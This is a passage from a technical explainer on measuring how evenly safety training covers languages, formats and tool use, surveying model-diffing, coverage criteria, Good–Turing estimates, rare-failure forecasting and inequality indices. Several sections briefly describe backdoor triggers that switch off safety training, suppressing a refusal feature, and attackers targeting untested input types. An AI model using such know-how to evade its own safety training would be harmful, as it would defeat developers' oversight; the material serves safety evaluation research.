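where entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. They let both models continue from the highest-scoring positions and looked for differences in the results. Most were about formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around an equation.

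Divergence could still be useful for finding safety changes despite this result, because the other methods also found mostly formatting and style differences between these two versions. But the score is highest for complete reversals. In the refusal example from the first section, the rise in English refusals from 20% to 90% gives a score of about 1.4, while the rise from 20% to 30% in the other language gives about 0.03. A search for high scores would therefore lead to English, where training worked, rather than to the language that still needs attention.

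### Dictionaries of internal features

The tools above use only a model's outputs. Others use its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct these activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. Many of the features correspond to something recognisable, such as apologies or legal language.

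A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models. Each feature has a separate vector for each model, and a feature whose vector is long in the fine-tuned model but close to zero in the original probably came from fine-tuning. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes because only a few features can be active at once, and the crosscoder reconstructs activations most accurately when those are features that both models share.

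*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second goal of predicting the difference between the two models' activations. Shared features can't contribute to this prediction, so it depends on the remaining 80% of the dictionary. Training uses about 200 million tokens, including answers from both models to the same kinds of prompts. The resulting dictionary has roughly 17,000 to 20,000 features from one middle layer. Researchers then examine the three features that differ most between the models, and strengthen or weaken each one to see whether the behaviour changes.

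In all ten test models, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters, the method found features that controlled the new behaviour, including a refusal feature associated with apologies and ethical language. However, every test model had a narrow change that the researchers already knew about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that simply subtracting activations on random text can reveal such changes, and Kassem and colleagues report that their method only matched this simpler one. Kocher and colleagues note that the subtraction method works less well when the training data also includes unrelated text. Real safety fine-tuning is part of a broad training mixture, so it is probably harder to detect than these tests suggest.

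Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a crosscoder for comparing models with different architectures. Researchers used it to find a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. When they suppressed this feature, the model tried to reproduce song lyrics, and when they amplified it, the model refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. But one comparison can produce thousands of features, only a few of which may matter, and the method does not show where a feature came from. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied it to frontier models.

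The number of new features found also depends on the choice of dictionary, so it is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changed a model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that a dictionary trained directly on the difference in activations yielded many more features specific to the chat model than a crosscoder did.

It is also hard to tell whether a feature changed because of the model or because of the text used to build the dictionary. One solution, described in Transformer Circuits Thread and reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is to update the dictionary in stages. Researchers change only the data in one stage and only the model in another, then follow each feature through the stages. This method requires the fine-tuning data, which outsiders usually lack.

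Dictionaries could still help map coverage. Once researchers have found a feature that controls refusal, they can check whether it activates on harmful requests in each region. That would help distinguish a region where the model does not detect harm from one where it detects harm but answers anyway.

### Directions in the weight changes

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) also compares the two models, but through their parameters. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and applies singular value decomposition, which breaks the difference into separate directions ordered by size. The method keeps the 20 largest directions from each of two weight matrices in every layer. When the fine-tuned model processes a prompt, the method measures how closely its activations line up with each direction and flags values outside the usual range.

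The method needs no training data. In tests on models with hidden triggers that switch off their safety training, it flagged 93% to 100% of uses of a trigger and less than 1% of ordinary prompts. On models trained to forget certain topics, it detected 36% to 95% of questions about those topics.

The method identified training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney in released versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen. Finding the effects of safety training this way is difficult because the largest directions show what changed most, and safety can be a small part of post-training, as it was in Olmo 3's chat mixture. The directions also have no labels, so researchers have to run text through the model to find out what each one does. A behaviour that safety training failed to change will not produce a direction.

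### Cache patching

Cache patching is a way to find where in the processing of a prompt a fine-tuned behaviour arises. As a model processes text, it stores numbers called keys and values in a KV cache. Earlier tokens affect the processing of later ones through these numbers. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had a fine-tuned model process the prompt and the original model write the answer from the resulting cache. They also swapped the two models' roles.

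The experiments covered 12 fine-tuned behaviours in each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The original model mostly picked up habits such as answering in German or refusing every request when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model largely lost them without its own cache. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly depended on which model's weights generated the answer. Harmful tendencies usually transferred through the cache, as habits did. A Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so on its own, but did 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for the whole conversation.

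Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially the last token of the prompt and those that were identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning stores the behaviour at positions that stay consistent during training. If ordinary safety training works the same way, refusals might spread easily to any request in the usual chat format and weaken when tools change that format. Their experiments did not test this.

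Cache patching can explain only behaviours that someone has already found, because researchers have to choose a behaviour and a way to score it before they start. The results also may not extend to larger models or broader training. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and the models relied less on the cache when the researchers trained all parameters or used a higher learning rate.

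### Why safety has no fixed location in the weights

Two studies suggest that current methods cannot find a fixed set of parameters on which safety depends. With such a set, developers could measure effect coverage by checking whether each input used those parameters, and they could protect the parameters during later training.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four methods for locating the parameters responsible for safety. They ran each method with ten different sets of harmful prompts and measured overlap as the number of parameters found every time divided by the number found at least once. They could not reproduce one method. For the other three, the overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, but in one case 0.01.

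The overlap fell further when the researchers removed parameters that also mattered for ordinary tasks, from 0.29 to 0.18 for one method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The methods also tended to identify different parameters when given prompts about different kinds of harm. The similarity of two prompt sets correlated with the overlap of their results at 0.51 to 0.77 for two closely related methods, but at only 0.12 to 0.28 for a third.

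These overlaps are less damaging than they look, because the measure is strict when there are ten sets. Suppose each prompt set identifies 100 parameters, with 80 shared by all ten sets and 20 unique to that set. The ten sets together contain 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 parameters, so the overlap is only 80/280, or 0.29, despite the large common core. If each set were a random 1% of the parameters, the overlap would be practically zero. The results show that the boundary of the "safety parameters" depends on the prompts used to find them, but they do not rule out a stable core. Li and colleagues also describe their findings as a test of consistency, not as proof that the methods never work.

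In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the weights instead of individual parameters. They took the main directions of the change from base model to aligned model, and also those of a separate change produced by safety training alone. Each set of directions defines a subspace, which contains all their combinations. They then trained the models further on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in the chosen subspace.

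The part of the mathematics update in this subspace improved the model's mathematics more than equally large parts in random directions. The part of the harmful update in the same subspace also made the model more harmful. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect, whether good or bad.

The next experiment used training data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Removing the chosen directions from the update made the model less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Mathematics scores dropped faster than when random directions were removed, while harmfulness dropped at about the same rate. The results were similar across five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, so a defence that protects such a subspace is likely to interfere with useful learning.

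Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces. This is compatible with the evidence that a single direction controls refusal, because two groups of prompts can vary along the same directions and still differ in their average position along one direction. The study is good evidence against a separate subspace for safety, but weaker evidence against a narrow signal that triggers refusals. Even if such a signal were reliable, researchers would still have to test which inputs activate it to learn what the fine-tuning covers.

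### Choosing a tool

The table compares what each tool can contribute to a map of many regions.

| Tool | Needs | Usable for many regions today? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates before and after | Answers from both versions, a grader | Yes, and shows the change still needed |
| Output divergence | Token probabilities from both models | Yes, but only the size of the change |
| Lists of boosted tokens | Token scores from both models | Yes, as clues to investigate |
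| Language-model summaries | Answers from both models | Yes, if run on each region separately |
| Feature dictionaries | Activations and heavy training | Not yet; best for explaining a known change |
| Weight directions | Weights of both models | No; finds large changes without naming regions |
| Cache patching | Full access to both models | No; explains one chosen behaviour |

Developers should base the map on failure rates, the only measure here that accounts for how much change was needed. This takes a manageable amount of compute. With 40 regions, 200 prompts each and three versions of the model (base, helpful-only and final), a developer needs 24,000 answers. At 500 tokens each, that is 12 million tokens, well below the 200 million used to train one Delta-Crosscoder. The developer can then use summaries to find unexpected changes in each region, and divergence to find where the model's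 predictions shifted before its answers did.

The internal tools become useful once the map shows a weak region, such as tool use where the model still fails to refuse 59% of harmful requests. If a refusal feature stays inactive on those requests, that would suggest the model does not recognise the harm, and training examples in the tool-use format might help. If the feature is active but the model complies anyway, the developer would need to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing.

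## Measuring how much the tests have reached

A map of failure rates includes only the regions that somebody chose to test. Software engineers have a similar problem, because a program can pass every test and still contain a fault in code that no test ran. They use coverage criteria to measure how much of the program their tests have run.

### Lines, branches and combinations

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run in at least one test. Suppose a program sets a refund of 10 if an order is late, and then prints the refund. One test with a late order runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. But when an order arrives on time, the refund has no value and the program crashes. Branch coverage would reveal this gap because it requires a test for each outcome of every condition. Neither measure shows whether the program's output was correct.

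Line coverage is almost useless for a language model because the software runs nearly the same lines for every prompt. Testers can count combinations of input features instead. With 10 languages, 12 kinds of harm, 5 formats and 4 tool settings, there are 10 × 12 × 5 × 4 = 2,400 combinations. At 200 prompts each, a full test would need 480,000 prompts.

Combinatorial testing reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of values appears together in some test, such as Swahili with fraud, or fraud with a web browser. These four features have 338 such pairs, and each test contains six of them. At least 120 tests are needed to pair every language with every harm, and 120 are enough to cover all the other pairs too. One way to build them is to number the languages from 0 to 9 and the harms from 0 to 11, then add the two numbers for each language–harm pair. The remainder when the sum is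 divided by 5 determines the format, and the remainder when it is divided by 4 determines the tool setting.

| What must appear in some test | Fewest tests | Share of the 2,400 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 12 | 0.5% |
| Every pair of values | 120 | 5% |
| Every combination of three | 600 | 25% |
| Every combination of four | 2,400 | 100% |

Pairwise tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three features combine. The 120 tests cover only a fifth of the 600 combinations of language, harm and format, so they would miss a failure confined to one combination 80% of the time. One prompt per test is also too few for a model that answers partly at random. With 20 prompts per test, or 2,400 in all, each language would have 240 prompts and each harm 200, enough to roughly estimate the failure rate for each.

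### Neuron coverage

Another approach is to measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. Researchers developed it for small networks, mainly to find inputs where a slight change flips the network's answer.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RACC* that neuron coverage, the share of a model's neurons that a test set activates, suits language models badly. Some versions require the normal range of every neuron over the whole training set, which is impractical to compute for a large model. Most neurons also have little to do with safety, so a recipe or a poem can raise the score as much as a harmful request. Further tests can barely raise the basic score, because an ordinary set of harmful prompts already activated at least 99% of the neurons in three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

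### RACC

RACC, short for Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, counts only internal activity related to safety. Testers first choose about 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, with equal numbers from each category of harm. They run these through the model and record its activity in several middle layers. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions along which this activity varies most. For a new prompt x, the concept activation on direction j is

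f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the model's activity on the prompt, μ is the average activity on the calibration set and v_j is the direction. Six criteria turn these activations into coverage scores.

| Criterion | What the score counts |
|---|---|
| Safety feature | Directions that some prompt activates strongly |
| Top-k feature | Directions that are among the two strongest for some prompt |
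| Feature intensity | Levels of activation reached, out of ten per direction |
| Semantic cluster | Groups of similar calibration prompts that some test prompt falls into |
| Pairwise concept | Pairs of directions that one prompt activates together |
| Cluster boundary | Groups with a test prompt far from their centre |

A good score should rise when testers add new kinds of harmful prompts, but not when they add padding. Wei and colleagues checked this by adding different kinds of prompts to a set from SORRY-Bench. The table gives the average change in the six RACC scores and five neuron-based scores.

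| Prompts added | RACC | Neuron-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | +1.74% | +7.77% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% |
| Successful attacks | +7.67% | +9.60% |

The neuron-based scores rose more than twice as much for harmless prompts as for harmful ones. This matters when testers use a score to choose prompts. From a pool in which half of the prompts were harmless or reworded, 70% of the prompts chosen using RACC were useful at the halfway point, compared with 25% for the neuron-based scores and the 50% that random choice would give. RACC's scores also rose by 52% on average when 100 prompts covered ten categories of harm instead of two, while the neuron-based scores rose by 1%.

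RACC measures coverage only of the harms in the calibration set. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues built the calibration set from two categories and then tested prompts from two others. Coverage on the three criteria based on groups and pairs was 34% lower than for prompts from the calibration categories. They reasonably present this as evidence that RACC measures specific concepts. But it also means that a developer who leaves cyberattacks out of the calibration set could get a high score without testing for them, and adding cyberattack prompts to the tests would raise the score little.

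The directions also seem to follow topics more than harm. The prompt that added most to the pairwise score was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. The fixed thresholds may not suit every model, since the ordinary prompts already scored 0.99 and 1.00 on two of the six criteria in Qwen. RACC needs access to a model's internal activity, and the researchers tried it only on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

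### The Good–Turing estimate

Line, pair and concept coverage all need a list of what there is to cover. Ecologists often have no such list, because nobody knows how many species live in a forest. They can still estimate how much a survey missed by counting the species it found only once.

The method comes from wartime codebreaking. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea largely to Alan Turing, who had used it against the Enigma cipher. Turing's own justification is lost, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), but a short derivation is possible. Suppose that each sample belongs to type x with probability pₓ. After n independent samples, the probability that type x has not appeared is (1 − pₓ)ⁿ. The expected share of the population that belongs to unseen types is therefore

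Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ

Types that have appeared exactly once are called singletons. Any of the n samples could be the one appearance, so the expected number of singletons is

Σ n pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing this by n gives Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected unseen share after n − 1 samples. One extra sample makes little difference when n is large, so

estimated unseen share = number of singletons / n

The same result follows from removing each sample in turn and checking whether its type appears among the others. The type is absent exactly when the removed sample is a singleton.

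Suppose a developer draws 1,000 requests at random from real use and labels each one by language, topic and format. If 120 combinations appear exactly once, the estimated share of future requests with a combination missing from the sample is 120/1,000, or 12%. Observed frequencies alone would put this share at zero, because they divide all of the probability among the combinations that appeared.

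The estimate does not show how many combinations are missing. The 12% could consist of 240 combinations with a probability of 0.05% each, or 12,000 with a probability of 0.001% each. Chao1, another formula from ecology, estimates the number missing as roughly (singletons)² / (2 × combinations seen twice). If 40 combinations appeared twice, this gives 14,400/80 = 180 missing combinations, which is best treated as a minimum.

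Good–Turing is hard to beat by a wide margin. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) cites a proof that Good–Turing performs nearly as well as a method with advance information about the true probabilities. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used a search algorithm to find estimators for particular samples, with a mean squared error about 80% of Good–Turing's.

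### From species to software

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input counts as an animal, and the path it takes through the program counts as its species. The number of possible paths is usually unknown, so a tester cannot directly calculate what fraction of them the tests have reached.

In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested a library for reading images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths that only one input had taken. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the estimated chance had fallen to about 8 in ten million. At that rate, finding one more path would take about 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes. The tester can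 use this estimate to decide whether to keep going.

Estimates of the total were less steady. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 77.6% of the roughly 6,370 paths estimated by the Chao1 formula. After a week, the estimate had fallen to 5,408, which would mean the fuzzer had found 91% of the paths by hour 12.

If no input has crashed the program, the chance of finding a new path is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause a crash. This limit is less useful for language models, because a developer who finds no failures in 1,000 random requests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, much lower than the 12% in the example. Good–Turing instead estimates how much of real use falls in types that the developer has never examined.

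### Blind-spot mass

A type that appears once in a test is hardly better known than one that never appears. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the idea to types with too few samples, which they call under-supported states. If P(x) is the probability of state x in use, N(x) is its number of samples and τ is the minimum number required, then

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states with N(x) < τ

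The model's accuracy is then a weighted average:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on supported states + B × accuracy on the rest

The equation does not limit accuracy by itself, although Pal and colleagues call this a ceiling on accuracy. If the model is always right on under-supported states, B does not reduce accuracy. This can matter in practice. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was about as safe in languages missing from its safety data as in those included. Blind-spot mass measures data coverage or test coverage, neither of which determines effect coverage.

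Pal and colleagues' main result is a B(5) of 94.9% in two unrelated datasets, one of movements recorded by wearable sensors and one of 275 hospital admissions. They conclude that such blind spots are a general property of machine learning systems. The evidence for this is weak because the figure depends heavily on how finely they divide the data.

The wearable dataset has 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities. Five of the activities have 122 to 307 recordings each and together make up half the data. If each activity is one state, these five are well above the minimum of five samples, so B(5) cannot exceed about 50%. It reached 95% only after the researchers also divided the recordings by the sensor's angle and the intensity of movement. Putting all the recordings in a single state would give 0%, and putting each in its own state would give 100%.

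The hospital figure mostly reflects a small sample. The states were diagnosis codes cut to four characters, and 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that appeared fewer than five times. These admissions are a public demonstration sample from a database of hundreds of thousands, where the same codes would give a much lower figure. The exact match between the two datasets is therefore probably a coincidence.

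The paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing method, but it estimates P(x) as N(x)/n, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero. In the example with 120 singletons, this would make B(1) zero, while Good–Turing gives 12%. The Good–Turing value at any threshold equals the paper's value at the next threshold up, so the reported 94.9% is, if anything, too low for the states chosen.

The researchers tested the measure on sensor data and hospital records, not on the safety of language models. A safety team could still use it by estimating P(x) from real harmful requests and N(x) from its test prompts. The team could sort a random sample of those requests into regions, then add up the share in regions with fewer than, say, 200 test prompts. The result would depend on how the regions were chosen, but it would show how much real use the safety tests leave out.

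### Attackers do not sample at random

Both Good–Turing and blind-spot mass assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones. Ordinary users' requests may roughly fit this assumption, but attackers' requests do not. Suppose unseen types make up 0.1% of ordinary requests. An ordinary user would send one about once in 1,000 requests, but an attacker who discovers that one of these types works can send only that type and share it with others.

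Sampling from an attack generator does not solve the problem, because the estimates hold only for attacks it can produce. Böhme points out the same limit in fuzzing. Attackers also learn from their successes. AFL similarly saves inputs that reach new code and modifies them, which changes the probabilities during the test. In the image library, line coverage rose from 70.5% at ten minutes to 83.3% at fifteen, although the forecast was 71.7%. A safety estimate could fail in the same way after somebody publishes a new jailbreak.

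### Forecasting rare behaviours

Even a region with many test prompts can have failures too rare to appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts.

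Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

and estimates c and k from the ten riskiest test prompts. Suppose Q(100) is 0.1% and Q(1,000) is 1%. The values of −ln Q are then 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies them by two-thirds. The forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is 4.6%, and for one in 100,000 it is 13%. A test of 1,000 prompts can thus warn of a prompt that would succeed often, even if no test response was harmful.

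Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the greatest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind. The method also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the model and that the larger set of prompts comes from the same distribution as the smaller one.

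The forecasts require good estimates of very small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, obtain these with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and correct for the change:

estimate = average of [probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version] × [1 if harmful, 0 if not]

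Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time, and the unsafe version makes every such answer 5,000 times as likely. About 250 of 500 answers sampled from the unsafe version are then harmful. Each is given a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate for the original model is 0.05/500, or 0.01%. If the developer had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

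Repeated sampling also showed that testing one response per prompt can miss many harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Errors by the automatic judge could inflate this figure, since a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if no answer were harmful. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so errors probably do not explain most of the Llama result.

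Wording mattered too. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated 0.00001% chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama, while the most successful of 25 ordinary rewordings had a 28% chance. A test with one prompt in each of the 2,400 cells could therefore reveal little about the risk in any of them.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen prompts, and the predictions were accurate. But they randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into test and deployment sets. Unless they kept all rewordings of a request together, the test set contained another wording of almost every prompt in the deployment set. Predicting the risk of new kinds of request would be harder.

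For even rarer events, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights instead of its activity. The method needs no examples of the event to start. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The researchers tested it on simple events whose true probability they could check, such as the appearance of certain tokens, and on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Both methods need access to the model's weights, and both can give estimates that are far too low if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces.

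No method of extrapolation can detect a separate kind of failure that left no trace in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability of this. If a share ε of cases belongs to a rare group, the chance that a test of m cases contains none while a deployment of N cases contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If 1 in 100,000 inputs is of a rare kind, there is about a 99% chance that a test of 1,000 cases will include none of them while a deployment of one million will include at least one. A forecast based on that test would describe only the ordinary cases, however well it fitted them.

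Developers can reduce this risk by testing on more data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running GPT-5-series models on a random sample of real traffic before release. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, more often than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. It also estimated the actual rate better in six of nine categories of disallowed content. But a random sample of traffic contains few requests from rare regions, so developers would still have to write separate tests for those regions.

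## Measures of evenness from economics, ecology and other fields

Economists, ecologists and irrigation engineers have formulas for measuring how evenly something is spread, and a developer with failure rates for many regions can use them. The formulas mostly suit quantities with no upper limit, such as income. A failure rate cannot exceed 100%, and the same formula can give a very different result when applied to the safe rate, which is 100% minus the failure rate.

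The four-region table lists failure rates of 1% in English chat, 3% in other widely spoken languages, 6% in English tool use and 30% in rarely written languages. The calculations below use these rates as an example and count each region equally, so the average is 10%.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

Max Lorenz introduced his curve in 1905 to show how concentrated wealth was. To draw it for failure rates, a developer sorts the regions from lowest to highest rate and plots the running share of the total. The four rates add up to 40 points, of which the safest region accounts for 2.5%, the safest two for 10% and the safest three for 25%. If all the rates were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal line.

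The Gini coefficient, which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini proposed in 1912, is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. It also equals

G = [sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs] / (2 × n² × mean)

where n is the number of regions. The six pairs of regions differ by 2, 3, 5, 24, 27 and 29 points, a total of 90. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so G = 180 / (2 × 16 × 10) = 0.56. Zero means perfect equality. With four regions the maximum is 0.75, when one region has all the failures.

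Some researchers replace n² with n(n − 1), which raises the maximum to 1. *FedGA* (2025) does this when comparing how well one model works for each of the participants who trained it on their own data. On the four failure rates, that version gives 0.75 instead of 0.56, so a Gini coefficient is hard to interpret without its formula.

### The coefficient of variation and the Theil index

Statisticians compare the spread of quantities with different averages using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The four rates lie 9, 7, 4 and 20 points from their mean, which gives a standard deviation of 11.7 points and a coefficient of 1.17.

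The Theil index, from the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil, can divide inequality into a part between groups and a part within them. The formula is

T = average of (x / mean) × ln(x / mean)

For the four regions, T is 0.60, out of a maximum of ln 4, or 1.39. The two English regions have an average failure rate of 3.5%, and the other two have an average of 16.5%. If every region had its group's average, T would be 0.23, which is the inequality between the groups. The remaining 0.37 is within the groups, so the division between English and other languages accounts for only 38% of the inequality.

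Separating the rarely written languages from everything else explains 92% of the unevenness. A developer can compare groupings to find the feature that matters most, but each grouping should have the same number of groups, because dividing groups further can raise the explained share but never lower it. The share reaches 100% when every region is its own group.

### Pielou's evenness and Hill numbers

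Ecologists use Pielou's J to measure whether a few species dominate a community. *Does Evenness Even Exist?* (Alroy, 2025) defines J as H / ln S, where S is the number of species, H is the Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and pᵢ is the share of individuals that belong to species i. J is 1 when the shares are perfectly even. If we treat failures as the individuals, the shares are 2.5%, 7.5%, 15% and 75%, which gives an H of 0.79 and a J of 0.57.

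Reporting both J and the Theil index T is redundant, because J = 1 − T / ln n.

Hill numbers express diversity as a number of species. The Hill number of order q is

(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

and *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains it as the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity. Order 0 simply counts the regions that have any failures, which is four. Order 1, which is the limit as q approaches 1, gives 2.2, and order 2 gives 1.7. The failures are therefore about as concentrated as if two regions shared them equally.

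These measures are more natural for data coverage and test coverage, since a developer actually divides training examples and test prompts among regions. The test prompts in the four-region table were split 70%, 15%, 12% and 3%. Their Hill number of order 1 is 2.4, so the test is about as diverse as one divided equally between two or three regions.

Alroy analysed 3,095 species inventories and argues that ecologists should stop using evenness indices. Removing the most common species from each inventory changed the evenness index J so much that the rank correlation between the old and new values was only 0.755. When Alroy paired inventories with similar numbers of rare species, the correlation between their J values was 0.09.

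Safety data can have the same problem. Leaving the rarely written languages out of the four-region example raises J from 0.57 to 0.82. For a developer who wants an index that reacts strongly to the worst region, the worst-region rate is more direct. J also depends on how many regions the developer tested, so it misses untested types of input.

### Low-quarter uniformity

Irrigation engineers check whether all parts of a field receive enough water. They place containers across the field, run the system and calculate

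distribution uniformity = average of the lowest quarter / average of all measurements

In an example from LibreTexts' *Application Uniformity*, 20 cans catch an average of 2.0 inches of water and the five driest average 1.5 inches, so the uniformity is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75.

This measure makes sense only for something people want more of, so safety testers should apply it to safe rates. In the four-region example these are 99%, 97%, 94% and 70%, with an average of 90%. The lowest quarter is the region at 70%, so the uniformity is 70/90 = 0.78. If testers used failure rates instead, the lowest quarter would be English chat, the safest region, and the result would be 1/10 = 0.10.

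*Understanding Distribution Uniformity in Gravity Drip Irrigation Systems* (Elshikha, 2025) cites an engineering standard that rates uniformity of 75% to 87% as "good". A model that gives harmful answers to 30% of requests in some languages would get the same rating. The ratings suit irrigation because crops can often tolerate somewhat less water than average, so they should not be applied to safety.

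When there are many regions, the average of the lowest quarter is less affected by chance than the rate for the single worst region. With 40 regions, for example, it combines the ten worst. But it can hide one terrible region if the other nine are only slightly weak.

### Failure rates and safe rates

The choice between failure rates and safe rates changes every one of these measures.

| Measure | Failure rates | Safe rates | Value if perfectly even |
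|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.17 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Theil index | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Pielou's J | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Hill number, order 1 | 2.2 | 3.96 | 4 |
| Low-quarter uniformity | 0.10 | 0.78 | 1 |

The model looks very uneven in the second column and almost perfectly even in the third, although both describe the same answers. The differences between regions are identical in both columns, but each measure compares them with that column's average. A 29-point gap is large next to an average failure rate of 10% and small next to an average safe rate of 90%. A company could therefore make its model look fairer by reporting safe rates instead of failure rates.

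Health economists have the same problem when they choose between measuring health and ill health. *When the technical is also normative* gives an example where an index of health inequality between richer and poorer people is 0.095 for health and −0.152 for ill health. The values differ in size as well as in sign, although only the change of sign is expected. *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality* (Lambert and Zheng, 2011) shows that measures of relative inequality can even rank populations differently depending on this choice. Absolute measures, such as the standard deviation, avoid the problem. In the four-region example, the standard deviation is 11.7 points for both failure rates and safe rates.

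Lambert and Zheng also show that the variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the only index that both treats the two versions consistently and can be divided among subgroups. The variance of the four rates is 136.5, and the difference between English and the other languages accounts for 42.25 of this, or 31%. That share was 38% when the Theil index was applied to failure rates.

Another solution is to divide the observed inequality by the most that the average allows. For rates between 0 and 1, the normalised Gini of Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, is

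G* = G / (1 − mean)

where G is the ordinary Gini and both G and the mean use the same version of the data. This gives 0.56/0.9 = 0.625 for failure rates and 0.0625/0.1 = 0.625 for safe rates. The comparison is with a model that always fails in a tenth of its regions and never fails in the rest. Four regions cannot be divided that way, and a version of the index that takes this into account gives 0.75.

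Normalising can change the apparent trend as well as the level. Permanyer and colleagues examined hepatitis B vaccination in 152 countries from 1990 to 2012, when average coverage rose from 4% to 88%. The coefficient of variation fell throughout, and the standard deviation rose before falling. The normalised standard deviation was stable at first and then fell. Part of the change in the first two measures came from the changing average, because countries can't differ much when nearly all are close to 0% or 100%. A developer whose average failure rate falls from 60% to 2% should expect a similar effect.

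The normalised index rests on the value judgment that the most unequal situations are all equally unequal, whether one region in 100 always fails or half of them do. Permanyer and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither situation could become more unequal without changing its average, but other economists rank such cases differently.

### Evenness without safety

A model that fails 30% of the time in every region is perfectly even by all these measures. Its Gini coefficient, coefficient of variation and Theil index are 0, its J and low-quarter uniformity are 1, and its Hill number is 4. But it is no safer than the original model in any region and much less safe in three.

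Safety improvements can also make the Gini coefficient worse. If failures in English chat fall from 1% to 0% and nothing else changes, the Gini of the failure rates rises from 0.56 to 0.60. A developer who trained a model only to reduce the Gini would have a reason to make the safest regions less safe.

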